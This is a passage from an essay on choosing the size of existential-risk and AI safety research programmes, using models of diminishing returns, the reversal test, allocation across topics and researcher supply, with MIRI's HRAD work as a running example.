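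*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested Rescher's law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of people in each discipline with the number of first-rate contributors. The results supported the law except in each discipline's early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, quadrupling the effort doubles the progress, so each doubling of effort adds more progress than the last. The relation between the two numbers fluctuated a lot, and the number of first-rate contributors is an imperfect measure of progress.

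The exception matters here because research on a neglected risk is usually a young field. If young fields have square-root returns, a funder who assumes logarithmic returns will underestimate how much a large expansion would achieve. Cotton-Barratt's theory gives some support to the idea that young fields have better returns, since he expected returns to be better than logarithmic at the start of a field and worse at the end.

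*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues for roughly logarithmic returns on the grounds that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially. If that means a percentage of the conjectures still open, the evidence fits the Pareto distribution even better than it fits logarithmic returns. When an open conjecture has a constant chance of being proved each year and effort grows exponentially, its chance per researcher-year falls in proportion to 1/n and never starts to rise. The Pareto and logarithmic curves are very similar until researchers have solved a large share of the problems.

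### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Counting only cumulative researcher-years treats ten people working for ten years as equivalent to a hundred people working for one. A hundred people are more likely to try the same thing at the same time, and they have less chance to learn from each other's results. Economists allow for this with an equation due to Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A<sup>−β</sup> × I<sup>λ</sup>

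Here A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research going on at the time, and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder further improvements become as technology advances. λ measures how much faster the work goes with more people. Doubling the number of people doubles the speed if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Economists call this shortfall "stepping on toes".

When λ is 0.5, a hundred people working for one year put in about a third as much effective effort as ten people working for ten years. If the number of years is fixed, doubling the headcount multiplies effective effort by 2<sup>λ</sup>. On the logarithmic curve, the doubling therefore adds λ times the usual 10 percentage points, or 5 points when λ is 0.5.

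The equation also helps explain why progress looks logarithmic in some fields and not in others. In the long run, A grows as effective effort to the power 1/β, which is a square root when β is 2. The number of times A has doubled grows logarithmically with effective effort for any positive β. So two funders who agree that β is 2 might still expect different returns. One who thinks safety improves with the level of technology would expect square-root returns, while one who thinks it improves with the number of doublings would expect logarithmic returns.

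The best-known measurements come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. The OECD reports their finding that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, in line with Moore's law, while the research effort behind those doublings grew nearly twentyfold. By the end, a given amount of research therefore contributed about a twentieth as much to the rate of doubling as it had at the start.

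Bloom and his co-authors also studied productivity in the whole US economy. As Erdil and colleagues describe the data, productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research inputs grew by 5.15%. The ratio of the two growth rates is about 0.27, so research effort had to double nearly four times for productivity to double once. In steady growth, this ratio equals λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort.

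When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the same data, they got a similar ratio of about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 provided λ is positive. But their estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. The range within two standard errors runs from slightly below zero, where extra researchers don't help, to about 3, where doubling their number makes the work go eight times as fast.

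More careful statistics can do little to show whether progress per researcher fell because ideas got harder to find or because researchers got in each other's way. Productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data are only about as informative on this question as three independent observations.

A funder choosing a headcount for the next few years mostly needs λ, whereas the better-known ratio describes how progress responds to growth in research over the long run. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, so a λ somewhat below 1 seems sensible. Diminishing returns probably matter less for five people who talk every day than for 5,000 spread over many institutions, and they should matter less when the field has many separate problems.

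Forethought's more recent *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software is probably improving faster than the number of human researchers is growing. That would put the returns to research effort above 1, at least four times the figure for the American economy. Part of the difference may come from counting only researchers. Erdil and colleagues warn that growth in the computing power available for experiments also contributes to software progress, and an estimate that leaves it out would attribute its contribution to the researchers.

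Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for AI safety or any other existential risk. Because the estimates range from 0.25 to above 1, borrowing a figure from another field would be risky.

### Whether large fields stop absorbing new ideas

A large field could also have a problem if its members can no longer keep up with each other's work. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that readers who face too many papers turn to the famous ones, and that new ideas that arrive too quickly compete for attention before any can gain a following. They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, measuring a field's size by the number of papers it published each year.

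In the larger fields, the most-cited papers tended to remain the most cited from year to year. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 when a field published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

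Chu and Evans also measured how disruptive new papers were. A paper counts as disruptive if later work tends to cite it without also citing the papers it drew on. The shares in the table are theirs, and the numbers of papers are calculated by multiplication.

| Papers per year | Share disruptive | Number disruptive | Share highly disruptive | Number highly disruptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
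| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The shares fall steeply, but the numbers still rise. The first tenfold increase adds about 270 highly disruptive papers and the next adds 240, which is close to a logarithmic curve. The number of papers that are disruptive at all grows much faster. Rescher had expected output to grow more slowly the higher the standard of quality, and Wagner-Döbler found this pattern in the nineteenth-century data. Progress on an existential risk probably depends more on a few very good ideas than on the total number of papers, which is a reason to prefer the logarithmic curve.

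Some of the pattern may be due to age, since large fields are often old ones. To separate the effects of size and age, Chu and Evans compared years within the same subject, allowing for the calendar year, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. In this comparison, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The figures of 0.25 and 0.74 imply a rise of nearly 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so more than half of the apparent effect of size disappears. Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes.

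None of this should worry a funder choosing between 5 and 50 people. Even a field of 500 researchers, each publishing two papers a year, would only just reach the smallest size in the table. Crowding could matter at 5,000 people, although a large field might avoid some of it by splitting into subfields with their own journals and conferences.

### Where the logarithmic curve fails

A research group may need a minimum size before it works well. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three scientific fields and found increasing returns at some sizes and at least constant returns at the others, so at least some of the groups would have benefited from growing. A field as a whole can still have diminishing returns, because it can have few easy problems left and also have too many small groups. In that case, a funder could get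 more progress by merging two groups without hiring anybody.

Progress may also speed up before it slows down, which gives an S-shaped curve. One reason is that discoveries can make later ones easier. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models the difficulty of a question as depending on its distance from what people already know, and each answer improves their guesses about similar questions. The paper gives the example of proteins, where biologists have worked out more than 150,000 shapes by experiment, and these help researchers predict the shapes of similar proteins. The first few hundred would have been much less useful for this. On an S-shaped curve, a funder who notices that the fifth researcher added very little might stop adding people just before they become most useful.

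Some work has to happen in sequence. Carnehl and Schneider contrast their model with an earlier one by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein, in which researchers have to answer each question before starting the next. Suppose a theory needs five results, each of which takes two years and depends on the one before. Ten people would finish in ten years, after 100 researcher-years. A hundred people would also take ten years but use 1,000 researcher-years, so the extra 900 would achieve nothing. For work like this, λ is close to zero, and starting earlier helps much more than hiring more people.

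The curve is also wrong if one exceptional person would do most of the work. Suppose 100 people could join and exactly one of them would solve the problem, but nobody knows which. Each recruit then adds one percentage point to the chance of success, the hundredth as much as the first. If the funder can recognise that person in advance and recruit them first, the first recruit provides almost all the value. Both the curve and the supply of suitable people depend on how much researchers differ and whether anybody can tell beforehand.

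### How much the choice of curve matters

Because there are so many exceptions, some people doubt that anyone can write down a usable curve for talent. They might imagine a brilliant researcher who is worth a hundred others but couldn't make AI safe alone, whereas the right organisation could. A hundred times as much talent is fewer than seven doublings. They argue that if one person has almost no chance, seven doublings on a logarithmic curve won't give the organisation much of a chance either, so the curve must be wrong.

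This misreads the curve, because each doubling adds to the chance of success rather than multiplying it. In the example with a = 10 and b = 10,000, 10 researcher-years have no chance of success and 1,000 have a 67% chance. The critics are right that nobody can predict the bends in a real curve, but the funder still has to choose a size, and any choice assumes something about what more people would achieve. Trying several curves to see whether the decision changes is more useful.

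The table below compares five curves after 100 researcher-years, using the 20 basis points from the running example. A threshold curve applies when the funder knows exactly how much effort the problem needs.

| Curve | Chance of success by 100 researcher-years | Next researcher-year adds | Next 100 researcher-years add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic, from 10 to 10,000 | 33% | 0.029 basis points | 2.0 basis points |
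| Square root, certain at 10,000 | 10% | 0.010 basis points | 0.8 basis points |
| Square root, 33% at 100 | 33% | 0.033 basis points | 2.8 basis points |
| Threshold at 150 | 0% | 0 | 20 basis points |
| Threshold at 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the logarithmic and square-root curves both reach certainty at 10,000 researcher-years, the next researcher-year is worth almost three times as much on the logarithmic curve as on the square-root curve. If the curves instead match at 100 researcher-years, its value differs by only 15% between them. So a funder considering a small expansion should spend more time estimating what the present team is likely to achieve than choosing between these curves.

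The shape of the curve matters more for large expansions, so two funders could agree about hiring the next ten people and still disagree about hiring the next thousand. Both curves start from the same 33%, but after 400 researcher-years, the next researcher-year adds 2.3 times as much probability on the square-root curve as on the logarithmic curve. The square-root curve reaches certainty at 900 researcher-years, where the logarithmic curve is at 65%.

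The threshold curves show why a researcher-year can be the wrong unit for a decision. With a threshold at 150, the next researcher-year achieves nothing by itself, but another 50 would reach the threshold and gain the full 20 basis points. A funder who knew this should pay for all 50 or for none. Funders rarely know where the threshold is, though. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly across the doublings from 10 to 10,000 gives the logarithmic curve.

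## Comparing larger and smaller efforts

The commenter's test of halving and doubling MIRI is a good way to start choosing a size if the funder writes down what the smaller effort would lose and what the larger one would gain.

MIRI's HRAD research had four main topics: logical uncertainty, decision theory, how an AI system should learn about a world that includes itself, and how it could reason reliably about similar systems with much more computing power. With half the researchers, MIRI might have dropped two of these topics or spent about twice as long on all four. With twice as many, it could have tried to explain failures in existing AI systems, which Dewey thought was the most likely way to raise his credence. A funder can roughly estimate the value of losses and gains like these, but not of an impression that the team would still be making progress.

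The funder should then ask how large the effort ought to be without considering its current size. This is hard for anyone who knows the current size, but advisors who don't could help. The funder could describe the problem to all of them, ask some to suppose that five people are working on it and others to suppose that twenty are, and then ask each how many people should work on it. If the first group mostly answers six and the second mostly answers twenty, the advisors are relying on the headcount they were given instead of the problem.

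If half the size, the present size and double the size all seem about right, the funder can't choose between them by impression alone. This doesn't show that the effort should grow. The three sizes might be almost equally good, as they sometimes are in the running example.

### The reversal test

The commenter's worry resembles the well-known worry about status quo bias, the mistake of preferring an option just because it keeps things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers in both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose their own unreliable service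 and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for this bias. Somebody who thinks increasing a quantity would make things worse should consider decreasing it instead. If decreasing it also seems worse, they should explain why the present value is better than the values on either side. Most quantities can take many values, and only a few of those can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Bostrom and Ord were writing about whether to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering, but expected the test to apply to other reforms.

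A funder who opposes both hiring one more researcher and losing one is claiming that the team is at its best size. This would be surprising if the size came from whatever donors happened to give three years ago, but less so if an earlier funder had worked it out carefully. The funder could also reply that hiring and dismissing people are both costly, or that a change might seriously damage a team that works well. Bostrom and Ord accept such replies when there is evidence for them.

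They also describe a way to judge a size apart from the difficulty of changing it. Suppose a research team of ten lends five members to an emergency elsewhere and hires five replacements. A year later, the emergency ends and the original five want to return. If the funder would be glad to have fifteen people, ten was not the best size, and the only reason to stay at ten was the trouble of hiring. The comparison is fair only if the replacements have equally good jobs to go to, because otherwise the funder might keep them just to avoid dismissing anyone.

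Bostrom and Ord note that the reversal test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. A doubled team is four times the size of a halved one, so it is reasonable to think that the best size lies somewhere between them. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed a way to answer it.

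Dewey was ambivalent about expanding HRAD, so he didn't clearly fail the test. If a research effort is already the best size, its funder should be ambivalent about a small expansion, because the next researcher would do as much good elsewhere. But a funder who had no idea of the best size might also be ambivalent.

### Steady progress at any size

As far as Dewey knew, MIRI's staff thought the institute was large enough to make steady progress. A programme of almost any size could do so. If progress grows with the logarithm of cumulative effort, a programme that doubles its cumulative effort every ten years makes the same progress each decade, whatever size it started at.

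For example, one programme might grow from 50 to 100 researcher-years over a decade while another grows from 500 to 1,000. In the running example, each expansion would reduce existential risk by 2 basis points, or 200 millionths. The smaller programme would add 50 researcher-years, each reducing risk by an average of 4 millionths. The larger would add 500, each reducing it by an average of 0.4 millionths. Both teams could truthfully report steady progress, although an added researcher-year achieved ten times as much in the smaller programme.

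A funder can use a rate of progress to estimate the effect of a larger effort if it also knows how fast the effort is growing. Cotton-Barratt gives an example in which spending on medical research grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase in the total then adds roughly 0.6 months of healthy life, so doubling the total would add roughly 14 months. A funder of HRAD would need a comparable measure of its progress to do the same calculation.

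### Dividing the benefit by the headcount

A simple but potentially misleading way to estimate each person's contribution to a field is to divide the field's total benefit by the number of people working in it. Someone considering a career in AI safety did this in a table of the career's expected value under different beliefs. They gave the field a 10% chance of averting disaster in cases where advanced AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could plausibly matter, then divided that chance by the number of researchers they expected.

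A reader pointed out that this gives the average benefit, while someone choosing a career needs the marginal one. A field of 500 people should have much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000. The reader suggested assuming instead that each doubling of cumulative effort removes a certain percentage of the risk. If another doubling would remove 5% to 10% of it, the reader expected answers similar to those in the table but a bit smaller.

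The author agreed and added a correction to the table. The correction assumed that contributions shrink exponentially with each additional person. The rate depends on how much the field would lose if it were half as large, and the halving test supplied this missing input.

Knowing how much benefit a field would lose if it were halved isn't enough to determine how far the next person's contribution falls below the average. In a field that would lose a quarter of its benefit if it lost half its people, the next person would add about 27% of the average if contributions shrink exponentially, and about 36% if total benefit follows a logarithmic curve. The curves differ more on doubling the field, which would increase the benefit by 11% on the exponential curve and 25% on the logarithmic one. Asking about doubling as well as halving therefore helps the funder tell which curve is closer to the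 truth.

Another reader thought the objection was nitpicky, partly because the table's conclusion didn't depend on it. That seems right for the author's decision, which was mainly between AI safety and an ordinary academic career. AI safety looked so much better that dividing its value by three would have changed little. But a factor of three could easily reverse a choice between two topics within AI safety.

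There was also a good reason to use the average over people of different ability. A few researchers probably produce most of the value, so somebody who doesn't yet know how good they will be should use this average rather than a typical person's contribution. But it doesn't account for diminishing returns.

The average benefit per person helps a funder decide whether an effort should exist at all, because abandoning it would lose the whole benefit and free everyone working on it. To decide how large the effort should be, the funder needs the marginal value.

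### The best size in the running example

In the running example, 20 basis points (2,000 millionths) are at stake and the difficulty lies between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. According to the formula in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the marginal value after n researcher-years is:

2,000 / (n × ln 1,000) ≈ 290 / n millionths of risk

The next researcher-year is therefore worth 5.8 millionths after 50, 2.9 after 100 and 1.4 after 200.

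Suppose the same researchers could reduce existential risk by 1 millionth per researcher-year in their best other use. The effort should then grow until 290 / n equals 1, at about 290 researcher-years, or 29 people for ten years. The table compares this size with others. The last column subtracts what the researchers would have achieved elsewhere.

| Researcher-years | Expected benefit (millionths) | Next researcher-year adds | Benefit minus opportunity cost |
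| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 466 | 5.8 | 416 |
| 100 | 667 | 2.9 | 567 |
| 145 | 774 | 2.0 | 629 |
| 200 | 867 | 1.4 | 667 |
| 290 | 975 | 1.0 | 685 |
| 580 | 1,176 | 0.5 | 596 |
| 1,000 | 1,333 | 0.3 | 333 |
| 1,440 | 1,439 | 0.2 | about 0 |

At 290 researcher-years, the average benefit is 3.4 millionths, more than three times the marginal value. A funder who kept adding people while the average stayed above 1 millionth would stop at about 1,440 researcher-years, five times the best size. The programme would then do no more good than the same people could have done elsewhere.

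Being wrong by a factor of two loses much less of the net benefit. An effort half the best size loses 8%, and one double the best size loses 13%. Someone who settled on 290 people but felt that 145 and 580 would also be about right wouldn't be far wrong, so a funder has little reason to agonise over whether to support 25 people or 35. Larger mistakes are more serious, especially when there are too many people. An effort a tenth of the best size yields about 40% of the net benefit, while one ten times the best size does much more harm than good.

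If other groups will contribute 200 of the 290 researcher-years before the catastrophe would happen, this funder should add only about 90, or nine people for ten years.

The figure of 290 assumes that the funder commits to a total before the work begins. If people would recognise a solution when they found one, the funder could stop after a success and continue after a failure. After 290 unsuccessful researcher-years, the next one is worth about 1.9 millionths, because the funder now knows that the problem wasn't one of the easier ones. It would then make sense to continue to about 790. In practice, researchers also learn from partial results, which could change the decision in either direction.

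### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Best size in researcher-years |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 290 |
| Credence of 5% instead of 10% | 145 |
| Credence of 20% | 580 |
| Baseline risk of 1% instead of 10% | 29 |
| Other use worth 10 millionths instead of 1 | 29 |
| Other use worth 0.1 millionths | 2,900 |
| Hardest case takes 1,000 researcher-years instead of 10,000 | 430 |
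| Hardest case takes 100,000 | 220 |
| Square-root curve, certain success at 10,000 | 100 |
| Square-root curve, 33% chance at 100 | 900 |

On the logarithmic curve, the best size is proportional to the credence, the baseline risk and the share of that risk that success would remove. It is inversely proportional to the value of what the researchers would otherwise do. The limits on difficulty matter much less, because only the logarithm of their ratio enters the formula. Changing the upper limit by a factor of ten changes the best size by at most half.

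The shape of the curve matters more here than it did for hiring one more person. The two square-root curves give best sizes of 100 and 900. On the second curve, the funder would stop at 900 only because the problem would already be solved. Square-root returns also make the credence more important. On the first curve, reducing the credence from 10% to 5% would cut the best size from 100 to 25, which is to a quarter rather than to half.

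The most important input is usually the value of what the researchers would otherwise do, because it can vary by many orders of magnitude. For the mathematician whose alternative was an ordinary job, it was only about a thousandth of a millionth. The funder should keep employing people like that until the problem is solved, even if it takes 10,000 researcher-years. If the researchers could do 10 millionths of good elsewhere, the best size is only 29 researcher-years.

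The formula also applies only above about 27 researcher-years, the size at which the average benefit per researcher-year is highest. If it gives a smaller size, the right size is zero, because even the highest average benefit would be less than that of the other use. If the other use is worth 1 millionth, this happens when the credence is below about 1%. So even with a modest opportunity cost, the commenter's answer should change if the credence is low enough.

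### Several topics and one pool of researchers

The value of the other use often depends on how many people already work there. Suppose a field has 600 researcher-years to divide among three topics, and any researcher can work on any of them. The funder gives the topics a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of helping. At most one would help, and it would remove a fifth of the 10% risk. Mature programmes in the three topics would then reduce the risk by an expected 20, 40 and 60 basis points, respectively.

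The best division makes the next researcher-year equally valuable on every topic, because otherwise moving a researcher from one topic to another would help. With logarithmic returns and the same range of difficulty for each topic, this happens when each share is proportional to the credence times the benefit of success. The topics should therefore get 100, 200 and 300 researcher-years. The next researcher-year is then worth 2.9 millionths on all three, which is the value lost by taking one from any of them. The 10% topic gets 100 researcher-years instead of 290 because any more would be more valuable on the other topics.

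This division would reduce the risk by about 54 basis points. Giving each topic 200 researcher-years would reduce it by 52, which is 3% less, while putting all 600 into the favourite topic would reduce it by 36. So a funder who is unsure of the credences would lose little by spreading researchers fairly evenly, but could lose a third of the benefit by funding only the favourite.

If the ranges of difficulty differ, each topic's weight should be divided by ln(b/a), using that topic's own limits. The rule can also assign a topic too few researcher-years to achieve anything. With a pool of 60, for example, it would assign only 10 to the least likely topic, and they would achieve nothing. It would be better to drop that topic and divide the pool 24 to 36 between the other two.

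If returns are logarithmic, each topic should get researchers in proportion to its expected value. Some people suggest dividing resources in proportion to the chance that each topic is the best one, which can give a different split. Suppose one topic is certain to be worth 10 basis points, and another has a 40% chance of being worth 50 and is otherwise worthless. The certain topic has a 60% chance of being the better one, so it would get 60% of the researchers under the suggested rule. But the uncertain topic is worth 20 basis points in expectation, so with logarithmic returns it should get two thirds of them.

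The economist Robin Hanson has argued that researchers should spread their attention across future scenarios more evenly than the probabilities alone would suggest, because the first people to study each scenario make the fastest progress. He was defending his own work on whole brain emulation, the idea of running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He guessed that about 100 times as many people worked on ordinary AI, although ordinary AI probably wasn't 100 times as likely to come first.

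*How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* tested this argument with a simple model in which one of several scenarios comes about and the benefit is the square root of the effort put into that scenario. When the probabilities are known, effort should be proportional to the square of each scenario's probability, so likely scenarios get more than a proportional share. A 100 to 1 ratio of effort would then be right if ordinary AI were only ten times as likely as emulation. With logarithmic returns, ordinary AI would have to be 100 times as likely.

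Hanson's conclusion holds up better when people have little idea of the probabilities. If their estimates are pure noise, an even spread is best. The gains from a better division were also fairly small. With two scenarios, the best rule raised the average benefit from 0.71 under an even split to about 0.8.

Sometimes a funder can't compare the options in a common unit, for instance when they depend on different moral views. The calculation here requires a common measure of benefit, so it can't settle how to divide resources among such options. Open Philanthropy uses the term "worldview diversification" for putting significant resources behind several worldviews, though it says the split need not be even.

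### Why one person should still concentrate

A field should spread its effort across topics, but each member should usually work on only one. One person adds too little to change a topic's marginal value, so they should spend all their time on the most valuable topic. Splitting their time would also mean learning several subjects instead of one.

If the three topics already have 50, 200 and 350 researcher-years, one more researcher-year is worth 5.8 millionths on the first, 2.9 on the second and 2.5 on the third. Somebody with three years to give would achieve the most by spending them all on the first topic, even though it is the least likely to help. Spending a year on each would achieve about a third less. If everyone joined the topic they thought most likely to succeed, each choice might seem sensible, but researchers would end up badly divided among the topics.

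A person therefore needs to know what others are doing, as well as which topic is most promising. Part of the case for HRAD was that it relied on assumptions no other group was exploring. Someone with Dewey's credences could agree that HRAD was less promising than learning to reason from humans and still think that the next researcher should join MIRI.

### When approaches overlap

In the three-topic example, the benefits add up because at most one topic would help. Often two approaches could solve the same problem, and once one has succeeded the other adds little. Say a funder has settled on 290 researcher-years when a new approach appears, with a 50% chance of removing the same share of the risk. What happens to the best size depends on when the new approach would work:

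- If its success is unrelated to whether the original research would help, the original benefit falls from 20 basis points to 10 and the best size falls to 145.
- If it would fail in exactly the cases where the original research would help, the benefit is still 20 basis points and the best size stays at 290.
- If it would succeed in all of those cases, the original research adds nothing and should stop.

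Ten teams whose methods all depend on the same assumption may amount to one large team, and a funder who counts them as ten independent chances will overestimate what they can achieve. But approaches can help each other. If learning to reason from humans would be reliable only with a theory of logical uncertainty, as Dewey thought possible, more work on one would make the other more valuable. Funding the two in proportion to their separate benefits would then undervalue the theory.

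### How people divide money between risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) studied how well people make a similar decision. They asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent risks. Participants knew the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability, with smaller amounts having a proportional effect. Their aim was to minimise the chance of any disaster happening.

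Humanity has to survive all three risks, so its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Elga and colleagues showed that the best allocation depends on the present chance of surviving each risk divided by how much the whole budget would raise that chance. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that risk's ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the two risks should share the money.

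Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of surviving one risk and a 50% chance of surviving another, and spending the whole budget on either risk would raise its figure by 20 percentage points. The best allocation spends three quarters of the money on the first risk, which brings both chances to 55% and the overall chance of survival to 30.25%.

Each participant solved six problems from a set of 120. They spread the money too evenly. On a measure that runs from 0, when one risk gets all the money, to 1.10, when all three get equal shares, participants averaged 1.03 in the first experiment, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. Elga and colleagues also fitted a simple model of how strongly people responded to each piece of information. People responded about 80% as strongly as they should have to how much the money would help, but only 27% as strongly to the present chance of survival.

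Participants didn't allocate the budget any better when the projects were described by how much they raised the chance of survival. They also didn't do better when told the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance, although this should have made the best choice easier to find. In that version, 59% failed a check of whether they were following the task, compared with about 34% in the other versions.

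These errors may be less harmful than they look. The reported comparisons show how people divided the money, not how much survival probability they gave up. In the example with two risks, an even split would lower the chance of survival by only a quarter of a percentage point. The participants were also members of the public, and the experiment had no diminishing returns, which give an expert dividing researchers among real topics a much better reason to spread them out.

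The present chance of survival also matters less when every risk is small. In an exchange with a reader, Elga compared two risks that humanity has a 90% and a 99% chance of surviving. Reducing the larger risk by a small amount is worth only 10% more than reducing the smaller one by the same amount. The difference is about 24% if humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the larger risk. In the running example, a further 5% risk from other causes would reduce the value of the programme from 20 basis points to 19, a difference that a funder can usually ignore.

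Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete allocations, each with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. They didn't test this, but it would be easy to do for research topics. For example, a funder could see that allocating 100, 200 and 300 researcher-years to the three topics has a total effect of 54 basis points, compared with 52 for allocating 200 to each.

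## Whether the supply of suitable people sets the limit

The best size in the running example was about 290 researcher-years, but a funder may not find enough suitable people to reach it. The supply limit is the number of suitable people the funder could recruit at an acceptable cost in the time available. If that limit is low enough, the commenter's rule of employing "as many as are available" gives the right answer.

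### Two pools of 60 researcher-years

Suppose the running example is a mathematical theory, and only six logicians are willing and able to work on it, for ten years each. Otherwise they would take ordinary jobs, which would reduce existential risk by about a billionth per researcher-year. Hiring all six would reduce the risk by an expected 519 millionths, and another researcher-year would still add 4.8 millionths. The funder should therefore hire all six and keep looking for a seventh. Hiring only three would give up 201 millionths of the expected reduction, or about 2 basis points.

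With so few people, the answer hardly depends on the funder's other estimates. The six should still join even if they could reduce the risk by 4 millionths a year elsewhere. They should also join if they could reduce it by 1 millionth a year elsewhere and the funder's credence were 3% instead of 10%. The commenter on Dewey's write-up gave the same answer at 10% as at a higher credence, which makes sense if they think very few people could do the work.

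Now suppose the 60 researcher-years come from machine learning researchers, who would be equally useful on a practical topic with a 30% chance of helping. The practical topic is otherwise like the theory, so a mature programme there would reduce the risk by an expected 60 basis points instead of 20. The table gives the expected benefit, in millionths of risk, for different amounts of work that others will do on the practical topic anyway. It assumes that at most one of the two topics would help.

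| Others' researcher-years on the practical topic | All 60 on the theory | All 60 on the practical topic | Best division of the 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 519 | 1,556 | All on the practical topic |
| 30 | 519 | 954 | All on the practical topic |
| 100 | 519 | 408 | 40 on the theory, 20 on the practical topic (560) |
| 300 | 519 | 158 | All on the theory |

If nobody else will work on the practical topic, putting everyone available on the theory loses two thirds of the possible benefit. If other people will put 300 researcher-years into it, all 60 should go to the theory, even though the theory is only a third as likely to help. So the commenter's rule can be right even for people who could work on a more promising topic, if others have already used up the best opportunities in it.

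### How far money can raise the limit

A seventh logician might join for higher pay, after a year of training, or once one of the six has time to supervise. So the number of people available depends partly on what the funder does.

Raising pay can be an expensive way to add people. Suppose 50 people would work on a topic for $200,000 a year and 60 would do so for $220,000. If the funder has to pay everyone the same, hiring the extra ten raises its annual wage bill from $10 million to $13.2 million. That is $320,000 for each extra person, because the first 50 also get a raise.

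Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this effect in American wage data. Most research spending pays salaries, and the supply of scientists responds little to pay, so a significant fraction of any increase in government spending goes into higher wages. The effect was strongest for scientists whose work related to defence, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a magazine article about the study, reports that mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such raise.

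Postrel wrote that most of the money went into salaries instead of additional research. Goolsbee himself concluded, more moderately, that conventional estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. The true effect would then be 67 to 77% of the conventional estimate, with wages absorbing about a quarter to a third.

Goolsbee also found that government spending crowds out private research, because firms without government money have to pay their scientists more too. Something similar could happen in a small field. A funder that hires a researcher away from another safety group at a higher salary may not have added anyone to the field.

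Over a longer period, higher pay should draw more people into training. Economists have wondered what a shortage of engineers could mean when wages can rise. In 1959 Arrow and Capron attributed such shortages to rapid shifts in demand. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, asked which side of the market for scientists and engineers the government should support. A research grant for the six logicians adds to demand, while a doctoral scholarship adds to supply. The scholarship takes years to produce a researcher, but it adds to the number of researchers instead of only raising the pay of the existing six.

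Recruiting established scientists from other fields is quicker, but they are reluctant to move. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied competitions in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside roughly $2 to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He looked at how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money available and on how similar the topic was to their previous work.

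Similarity affected whether scientists applied much more than money did. The most similar 1% were far more likely to apply than anyone else, and being in that group had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to be willing to change direction by 30%, on his measure of similarity. That is much more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. He also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and on subjects closer to the grant's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

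These figures come from biomedical science, where changing direction can mean changing a whole laboratory, and a mathematician might well switch for less. Targeted competitions also attracted more productive scientists, which Myers thought might more than make up for their extra cost. It still seems sensible to look first for people whose work is already close to the topic, and for students who haven't specialised yet. A funder could also pay for the cost of changing topic. Myers knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories.

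Switching costs also affect the two pools in the running example. Probably few established researchers would be equally useful on two topics, because they would have to know both already. Many specialists would therefore be less useful on other existential risk topics than their talent suggests, so the commenter's rule is right more often for them than for students.

When the US government doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, the number of scientists applying for the NIH's main research grants grew much less than the budget did. Appendix data in Freeman and Van Reenen's *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) imply that this number rose by about 17%. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new grants rose by 30%, from 3,476 to 4,526, and the average new grant grew by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000, before adjusting for inflation.

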